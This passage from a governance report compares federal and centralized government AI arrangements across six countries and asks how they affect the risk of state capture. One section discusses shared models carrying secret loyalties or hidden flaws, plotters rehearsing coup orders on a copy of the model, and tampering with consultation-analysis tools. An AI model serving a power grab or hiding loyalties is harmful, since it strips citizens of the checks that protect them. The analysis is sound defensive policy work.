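Brazil offers some support for consolidation. A single national court runs its elections, and it ratified Bolsonaro's defeat quickly, without the weeks of litigation that followed the American vote. But this central system seems to have worked well because no one person could choose who ran it. The president appoints only two of the court's seven members and must choose them from candidates nominated by the supreme court. Kaufman and colleagues credit federalism with part of the court's independence, because Brazil's many regional parties made it hard for Bolsonaro to assemble a majority to change the rules.

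### How Chávez got past the governors

Venezuela had 23 states with elected governors when Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, and regional parties held ten of the governorships. Several of his strongest challengers over the next fifteen years were current or former governors of wealthy states, and he overcame them without abolishing their offices.

Venezuela's states got almost all their money from the national government. Chávez redirected oil revenue and sales tax to welfare programs and local councils that the national government controlled, so governors had less to offer voters. He also had a loyal majority in the legislature, which let his supporters take over the national courts and the electoral council. Before the 2008 state and local elections, the council disqualified more than 300 opposition candidates on charges of corruption. Prosecutors brought corruption charges against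 Manuel Rosales, who had run against Chávez in 2006, and he went into exile.

Opposition governors had some police and used them in the early 2000s to protect opposition marches. These forces were much weaker than the National Guard, which had about 33,000 officers and answered to the national government.

India's national government has more direct powers over its states. The Supreme Court stopped Modi's government from taking over two of them in 2016, but in 2019 the government ended the statehood of Jammu and Kashmir and ruled it from Delhi. Opposition-run states refused to carry out parts of a national citizenship policy that discriminated against Muslims, which slowed Modi but could not block him decisively.

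Gardner finds in *Can Federalism Protect Subnational Liberal Democracy from Central Authoritarianism?* that regional governments often resist an authoritarian center, but the center tends to punish and suppress them. He thinks the most likely result, whether or not the country is federal, is some form of competitive authoritarianism, in which opponents can run for office but face heavy disadvantages. He calls for more research before anyone draws firm conclusions.

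Michel (2024), in *The Subnational Roots of Democratic Stability*, is more optimistic. He studied close regional elections in Latin America between 1990 and 2021. A region where the opposition barely won probably resembles one where it barely lost, so comparing them is closer to an experiment than comparing whole countries. Michel argues that governing a region gives an opposition party money and visibility, which make it more competitive nationally. National legislators then have more reason to restrain the president. On this account, regional power helps mainly by preparing an opposition to win the next national election, even if governors cannot block the president themselves.

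### States as a check, and states that need checking

American states also restrain presidents by running federal programs. Congress often has states carry out a law alongside a federal agency. *Federalism as a safeguard of the separation of powers* (Bulman-Pozen, 2012) argues that these states act as agents of Congress against the federal executive. When a state and a federal agency disagree about a program, the state can claim that its reading is closer to what Congress intended, and the agency has to defend its own reading on the same grounds. Bulman-Pozen notes that the state can also ask a court or Congress to intervene. The recent dispute over food aid records followed a similar course.

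She considers this more practical than many proposals for restraining presidents, because it uses a large administrative state and partisan conflict instead of trying to remove them. But it works only if Congress has given the states a role. Young (2025), in *States in the Separation of Powers*, notes that since the New Deal, American federalism has come to rely on checks and balances and offers states few of the older formal protections. If Congress let a federal agency decide benefit claims with its own AI, the states would lose both their role in the program and their means of objecting.

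The power that lets a state resist Washington also lets it mistreat its own people. In *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding*, Grumbach (2022) combined 51 measures, including gerrymandering, polling-place wait times and voter registration rules, into a yearly democracy score for each state from 2000 to 2018. He compared changes in the scores of states that came under full Republican control with changes elsewhere. Republican control lowered a state's score by 0.44 to 0.48 standard deviations. Close party competition and polarization had much smaller effects.

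North Carolina fell from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom. After redrawing the state's districts, Republicans won ten of its thirteen congressional seats in 2018 with about 50.3% of the two-party vote.

People who think strict voter ID laws are reasonable may dispute what the index counts as undemocratic, and Grumbach acknowledges that some of the restrictions have majority support. His result held across 100,000 random weightings of the measures, but this does not show which measures belong in the index. He also stresses that today's differences between states are far smaller than those under slavery or Jim Crow.

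Gibson's *Boundary Control* (2013) studies local authoritarian rule in countries that are democratic at the national level. One example is Carlos Juárez, who dominated the Argentine province of Santiago del Estero for decades and waited out several military governments in comfortable exile. When he returned from exile in 1983, he told a reporter, "Santiago del Estero is Carlos Arturo Juárez. I say it without vanity." Gibson argues that rulers like Juárez try to keep political conflict inside their province, while their opponents look for national allies.

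Gibson applies the same theory to the American South after the Civil War. National laws gave citizenship to four million people, but Southern states later took the vote away from most Black citizens, and white Democrats ruled the region for generations. Federal enforcement of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 did much to end this. A rule that kept state AI systems entirely out of federal reach could therefore stop a president from tracking opponents in some states, while preventing federal investigators from finding out that a governor was doing the same in others.

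### Which of these checks survive AI

Counterbalancing works because the members of rival organizations fear for their own futures. An AI system that flies a drone or assigns guards has no career to protect, but its developers could train it to refuse any order to help seize power. That might work better than fear, because such a system would still refuse after the plotters had announced victory. But if the system were built to obey anyone with the right password, plotters who got the password could control it.

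Rival forces also watch each other, and AI could help them do this if each had its own sensors and its own people reading the alerts. If both forces used the same model, a secret loyalty or hidden flaw in it might make both systems miss the same plot. The guard would still have its own budget and commander, but its warnings would no longer be independent of the army's.

A shared model would also remove much of the plotters' uncertainty. Army officers can't ask a presidential guard how it would respond to a coup without alerting it. If the guard's machines run on the same model as the army's, the officers could give their own copy the planned orders a thousand times and see what it does. The guard's copy might have different instructions, so the test would not be perfect. Choosing a different model would make the guard harder to predict, but probably still partly predictable, since models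 from different companies often make the same mistakes.

These losses are much smaller while people still command both forces. A guard commander who uses the army's AI to plan patrols still has as much to fear from a coup, and can ignore the software or switch it off. The danger grows as AI replaces the officers and soldiers whose fear of demotion would have led them to resist.

A government might respond by building a separate AI-run force to protect itself from the army. De Bruin's work suggests that this could be dangerous at first, since officers might attempt a coup before the new force was ready. It is unclear how far this applies to the United States, because her book covers traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them. Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* quotes her saying she never expected anyone to find it relevant to the United States.

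Counterbalancing may not hinder an executive coup, and may even help the leader, because the rival forces exist to protect the ruler from the army and usually answer to the ruler. After officers briefly overthrew Chávez in 2002, he purged the military and created a national militia and neighborhood "communes" as counterweights. These made another coup less likely to succeed while he removed the remaining checks on his power. An AI-run guard under a president's personal control could provide the same protection without having to recruit anyone.

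The forces and systems that could hinder a sitting president are the ones the president cannot command, staff or fund. American governors have some of these, including state police and the National Guard, until the president calls the Guard into federal service. Venezuela's governors under Chávez were also elected and had some police, but they depended on him for money. An American state that ran its police and benefits systems on a federal AI platform, at a federal discount, would move closer to their position.

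## Centralized AI units in Britain and Singapore compared with federal systems

Neither Britain nor Singapore has states like Michigan or Texas, whose powers the constitution protects from the national government. Both have central teams that build AI tools for officials in many departments. If dispersing AI systems protects against capture of the state mainly by putting them under independent authorities, these two countries should have less protection than federations such as Germany, Australia and Canada. But Britain, at least, has centralized government AI much less than its constitution would allow.

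### Britain's central teams

The Incubator for AI (i.AI) has about 60 staff, most of whom it hired from outside the civil service, according to its *About us* page. That is roughly one for every 9,000 British civil servants. It has struggled to recruit. It spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025 and had only 46 employees that June, according to Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025), which cites the Financial Times.

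The team's best-known tools belong to a package called Humphrey, named after the fictional civil servant in the BBC comedy *Yes, Minister*. London Daily's *UK Government Introduces 'Humphrey' AI Tools to Enhance Civil Service Efficiency* lists some of them. Consult sorts public responses to government consultations, Parlex analyzes parliamentary debates, Redbox helps prepare briefings, and Lex does legal research.

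The UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* reports that Consult has supported 38 consultations in 10 departments, saving tens of thousands of hours and millions of pounds. DSIT (2026), the science and technology department that housed i.AI, had earlier reported savings of 2,418 staff hours and £200,000 on three consultations. At that rate, 38 would save about 31,000 hours and £2.5 million, so the later claim is plausible.

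The government plans to make Consult available to every central department from 2027, but the plan does not require any of them to use it. If they all did, someone who could change its instructions might make opposition to a policy look smaller than it was in any department's consultation. DSIT found the tool as accurate as human reviewers, which is reassuring about honest mistakes but does not rule out tampering. Officials would have to keep reading a sample of the original responses to detect tampering.

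The Government Digital Service (GDS) is much bigger. It runs the login that citizens use for more than 200 public services, and 1,226 staff moved with it into DSIT in 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Not just a policy department*. It spent £395.9 million in 2025–26 and planned to spend £618.7 million the following year, though much of this pays for services that have little to do with AI.

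The Government Digital Service (GDS) mostly persuades departments and offers them tools and support. In early 2026 it began giving government programmers licenses for coding tools from several companies, including GitHub Copilot, Gemini and Claude, according to the Central Digital and Data Office's *Join AI Engineering Lab and help shape the future of digital government* (2026). GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) describes departments running their own AI projects, such as one in probation, while the center helped them move faster and shared what they learned. GDS does not control departments' hiring or pay, according to a summary of parliamentary correspondence by Beyond the Vote (2026).

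AI adoption is uneven across the British civil service. In the latest civil service survey, 57% of staff at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said AI tools saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 27% across the civil service. The Institute for Government, a think tank, says DSIT at first struggled to influence other departments.

### A new prime minister rearranges it

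Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT almost immediately. GDS went to an enlarged culture and digital department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AI strategy and for getting civil servants to use AI went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The announcement did not mention i.AI, and the government's website still lists the team under GDS but gives it a Cabinet Office email address.

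A new AI Taskforce leads AI adoption across the public sector. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, reports directly to Burnham, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The taskforce itself reports to the AI minister and the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant.

Formal responsibility for technology policy is now scattered across the British government, as *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes, but command authority over AI moved closer to the prime minister. The people who operate many of the shared services now work for a different minister, who could question an unusual instruction before passing it on. This is a modest obstacle, because Burnham can dismiss that minister.

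The AI Security Institute also moved into the prime minister's office. It has tested more than 30 advanced models and is probably the part of the British state best able to check a model for secret loyalties. The move raises the Foundation for American Innovation's concern about evaluators who answer to the executive, though nobody has suggested that Burnham wants a model loyal to him.

A new OneGov Delivery Agency, unrelated to the American purchasing deals of the same name, will handle recruitment, pensions and security vetting for the government. It will operate at arm's length from ministers. This independence matters because a faction that could influence vetting could keep its opponents out of sensitive jobs in every department.

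Burnham also scrapped a planned national digital ID, about a week after DSIT's annual report described the scheme as going ahead. He had opposed Starmer's original plan to make it compulsory, and Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to 'rewire government'* reports that he wanted to use the savings to cut tax on electricity bills. The episode shows how easily a new leader can undo a central program, and how much depends on who that leader is, since another might have made the ID compulsory again.

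### What Britain keeps separate

England and Wales have 43 local police forces, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have one each. Ministers provide much of the money, but chief constables decide whom to investigate and arrest, and a prime minister has no right to direct those decisions. In January 2026 the government proposed merging forces and creating a National Police Service. These changes could give small forces better technology than they can afford now, but would also leave fewer chief constables to refuse an improper request.

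England's health service has its own large data platform, which Palantir supplies under a seven-year contract worth £330 million. Each hospital trust has a separate copy and controls its own patients' records. Access to one trust's copy therefore does not automatically give access to another's, but a flaw in Palantir's software could affect them all.

Defense has a separate platform too. The Royal Navy, the UK Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade use Cobalt, a mission system from the British company Arondite. In December 2026 the government gave Arondite £3.1 million to let the armed forces switch between AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). As with Maven, every model would still run inside one company's software.

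A second contract pays the company Doubleword £2 million to run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on computers in Britain. A foreign supplier could not switch these models off, whether in a dispute or because the government was misusing them.

The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland decide for themselves whether to adopt i.AI's tools. Scotland let the team test Consult on one of its consultations, which gave i.AI no continuing power over Scottish systems. English councils have been able to use Extract, which digitizes planning documents, since May 2026. The team also tested Minute, a note-taking tool, with 400 users in 22 councils and then published the code. A council can run its own copy of published code under its own administrators. This saves on development without tying the council to a shared platform, but the council may also copy any flaws in the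 code.

These separations have weaker legal foundations than those of American states. Parliament created the devolved governments and can legally change their powers, although doing so against their will would provoke intense political conflict. English local government has even less protection. In 1986 Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the Greater London Council, whose Labour leaders had been among her most prominent opponents.

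### Singapore's shared tools

Singapore's Government Technology Agency, or GovTech, builds technology for the whole government. It has its own management but belongs to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, whose minister sits in the cabinet. Its tools include Pair, a chat assistant for officials, and AIBots, which lets them build chatbots from their agency's documents without programming. By 2025, tens of thousands of Singapore's roughly 150,000 public officials had used Pair, a far larger share than had used Humphrey in Britain.

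Singapore relies on more than one supplier. The digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament that it uses both local capabilities and foreign partners, and weighs security, resilience and cost along with performance.

Data is much easier to combine in Singapore than in the other countries discussed here. The Public Sector (Governance) Act of 2018 lets ministers direct public agencies to share data with one another. An official who misuses shared data can go to prison for up to two years, but the Act offers little protection against a direction from the government itself. Singapore's general privacy law does not apply to public agencies.

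A dispute over police access to contact-tracing data tested these arrangements during the pandemic. Singapore's GovTech had built TraceTogether, an app that recorded which phones had been near each other, and ministers had assured the public that they would use the data only for tracing infections. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. The police had already done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament quickly passed a law limiting police use of the data to seven kinds of serious crime.

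Public criticism therefore changed the policy, but the legal change still went beyond the original promise. The government controlled the app, the police and a large majority in parliament. No separate authority held the records and could have made the police go to court for them, as Michigan did with its voter rolls.

Singapore has separate technology agencies for some of its most sensitive work. The Home Team Science and Technology Agency serves the police and other security bodies, the Defence Science and Technology Agency serves the armed forces, and Synapxe runs technology for public health care. All three ultimately answer to ministers in one cabinet, though an outsider counting platforms might consider the system fairly dispersed.

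Singapore's People's Action Party has governed since 1959 and won 87 of the 97 elected seats in 2025. Parliament can remove the prime minister with a vote of no confidence, but most of the votes would have to come from the party's own members. An elected president can block some senior appointments. The anti-corruption bureau reports to the prime minister, but if the prime minister objects to an investigation, the bureau can continue it with the president's approval.

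That safeguard is easy to underrate. In 2023 the bureau began investigating the transport minister, S. Iswaran, who later went to prison. But the prime minister had agreed to this, so the case did not show what would happen if the bureau wanted to investigate a prime minister who refused consent.

### Germany's state police and Palantir

Each of Germany's sixteen states has its own police, and each decides what software to buy. Hesse began using Palantir's data analysis software in 2017. North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria followed, and Baden-Württemberg signed a five-year contract worth about €25 million in March 2025, before its parliament had passed a law allowing the police to use it. The other twelve states had not bought it by late 2025, and several had said they did not want to.

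The software searches databases that police previously had to check one at a time. An investigator can start with a name or a car and find connected people, addresses and past incidents. The results can include witnesses and victims as well as suspects, because they are in police files too.

In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the laws that allowed this kind of analysis in Hesse and Hamburg, but it did not ban the software. It reasoned that combining records can reveal new things about a person, so analysis is itself an intrusion even if the police lawfully collected every record. The police need a stronger justification the more data the software may use and the more sophisticated its methods are.

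Both laws let the police use the software to prevent serious crimes without requiring a sufficiently specific danger. The court held that this threshold was too low for such broad powers. A state could keep a lower threshold if its law restricted the types of data and methods the police could use, and the court said self-learning systems in particular needed safeguards. Hamburg, which had not used its power, lost it immediately. Hesse, which used the software thousands of times a year, got until the end of September 2023 to write a better law.

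American states protect their residents mainly by refusing federal demands. In Germany the court also protected residents from their own state's police, and its reasoning applied to all sixteen states. Common legal limits like these are a form of consolidation that hinders capture, because they do not require common databases or administrators. They still need enforcing, and in 2025 the Society for Civil Rights, a legal group that had brought the 2023 case, filed a complaint against Bavaria's law.

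Buying the same product nationwide would be easy, because Bavaria negotiated a contract in 2022 that other states and the federal government could join without holding their own tenders. The federal interior ministry declined to join in 2023. In 2025 the Bundesrat, the states' chamber of parliament, called for a jointly operated analysis platform, and a new interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, reopened the question of using Palantir. Supporters reasonably argue that criminals cross state borders and that police should not miss an attack because the warning is in another state's database.

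A joint platform could still keep each state's files separate and require a reason for every search of another state's files. But the states might find it hard to leave once their investigations depended on it. They are already standardizing police systems through a program called P20, which began with a 2016 agreement among the interior ministers.

Germany's federal government created a Ministry for Digital and State Modernization in May 2025. Most major federal technology spending now needs its approval. Defense, policing, intelligence and tax administration are exempt, so the ministry has the least control over the systems a faction trying to capture the state would most want. It also has no authority over the states, which have bought or developed their own writing assistants, such as Baden-Württemberg's F13 and Hamburg's LLMoin.

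The German states' control of police is unusually important because of the country's history. In July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen used a presidential emergency decree to depose the government of Prussia, the largest state, and take over its police. Prussia's ministers went to court instead of resisting by force. When the Nazis came to power six months later, they inherited a police force already under national control.

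Germany's federal government can take command of a state's police only in a grave emergency that the state cannot or will not handle, and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, can end the takeover at any time. American governors have no such collective veto when a president calls up the National Guard.

### Central services in Australia and Canada

Australia's national government offers its agencies a shared AI service, GovAI. iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more* reported a large expansion in July 2026. The service has not replaced separate purchases, such as agencies' Copilot licenses. Australian states run their own police and hospitals.

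Canada is centralizing further at the federal level. In September 2026 it launched Digital Transformation Canada, which will absorb the agency that runs departments' networks and data centers, and digital functions from three other departments. In *Implementing AI in Government*, Governance Matters (2026) says the change brings policy and money together, and welcomes it as a way to coordinate an unwieldy group of organizations.

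In 2016 Canada moved public servants in about 100 departments and agencies to a single payroll system, Phoenix, which then paid more than 100,000 of them incorrectly. No faction was behind the failure, which affected many departments at once because they shared the same system.

Canadian policing is also less dispersed than one might expect in a federation. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police, a federal force, works under contract as the provincial police in eight of the ten provinces. Those provinces set priorities, but a flaw in the force's systems, or a change made to them centrally, could affect all eight.

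### The countries compared

| Country | Model | Platform | Data | Purchasing | Command authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Several suppliers | Optional central tools; defense and health have their own | Mostly separate | Some central licenses, many separate contracts | Prime minister and cabinet, but not over police operations or devolved governments |
| Singapore | Several suppliers | GovTech's widely used tools; separate agencies for police, defense and health | Ministers can order agencies to share | Largely central | One cabinet |
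| Germany | States choose; four police forces use Palantir | Separate federal and state systems | Separate, with constitutional limits on police analysis | Central approval for much federal spending; states buy their own | Federal ministers for federal bodies; state governments for their police |
| Australia | Several suppliers | Optional GovAI, alongside agencies' own tools | Separate federal and state records | Mixed | Federal cabinet; state governments for their police |
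| Canada | Departments use various tools | Central networks and data centers | Separate federal and provincial records | Becoming more central | Federal cabinet; provinces, though most contract for federal police |
| United States | Several suppliers | GenAI.mil for most of the military; optional USAi for civilian agencies | Separate, despite federal efforts to combine it | OneGov deals and separate contracts | President for federal bodies; governors for states |

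The countries look most alike in how they source AI models, since all of them buy from several companies. They differ most in command authority. Britain's civilian platforms are more dispersed than the American military's, even though Britain has the more centralized constitution.

### What centralization changes

A prime minister with a central AI team needs fewer people's help to change how officials work, if those officials use the team's tools. In Britain the effect is still small, and most civil servants would not notice if Burnham ordered a change to Consult. A similar change to a chat assistant that a large share of officials use every week would matter more, especially if it affected how the assistant described their legal duties.

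Parliament can remove a prime minister faster than Congress can remove a president. Margaret Thatcher, Boris Johnson and Liz Truss all left office without a general election after losing the support of their own party's members of parliament. Impeachment has never removed an American president. A British leader caught using AI against opponents would risk a challenge from colleagues who want the job.

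But those colleagues have to find out and care. From 2015 to 2019, Australia ran Robodebt, an automated scheme that averaged people's annual income and used the result to claim, often wrongly, that they owed the government money. The method was unlawful, and government lawyers had warned of the problem before the scheme started. The governing party replaced the prime minister twice during those years, but Robodebt continued. A court case finally ended it, and the government repaid hundreds of thousands of people. Robodebt was an administrative failure rather than an attempt to seize power, but its victims were mostly poor and politically weak, like the people a faction might target first.

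Parliament also has to be sitting to check the prime minister. In 2019 Boris Johnson suspended it for five weeks during the Brexit crisis. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled the suspension unlawful, and members returned the next day. Parliament's ability to check Johnson had depended on judges he could not dismiss.

A prime minister with a large, loyal majority may face fewer obstacles than a president, because the same party controls the government and the legislature. In 2023 Britain's Supreme Court found that Rwanda was not a safe place for the government to send asylum seekers. Parliament then passed an act requiring courts to treat it as safe. Law-following AI would not stop a leader who dismantled checks through legislation. Germany's Basic Law makes this harder by allowing the constitutional court to strike down statutes and by forbidding amendments that would abolish the federal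 system.

In Singapore, dividing Pair into ten assistants would do little to restrain a determined prime minister, who could give ten ministers the same instruction. It would be a bigger obstacle to a GovTech administrator or a disloyal supplier, though GovTech's security staff might be better at catching them than ten separate teams would be.

Comparing a handful of countries cannot separate the effect of how a government organizes its AI from the effects of its constitution and party system. Singapore and Germany, for example, differ in size, electoral history and courts as well as in software. No faction has captured the state's AI in any of these countries, so there is no difference in outcomes to explain. Causation might also run the other way, because a government with few rivals will find it easier to centralize its AI. Comparing Britain before and after its July 2026 reorganization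 would hold the constitution constant, but the prime minister changed in the same week, which could also explain any difference.
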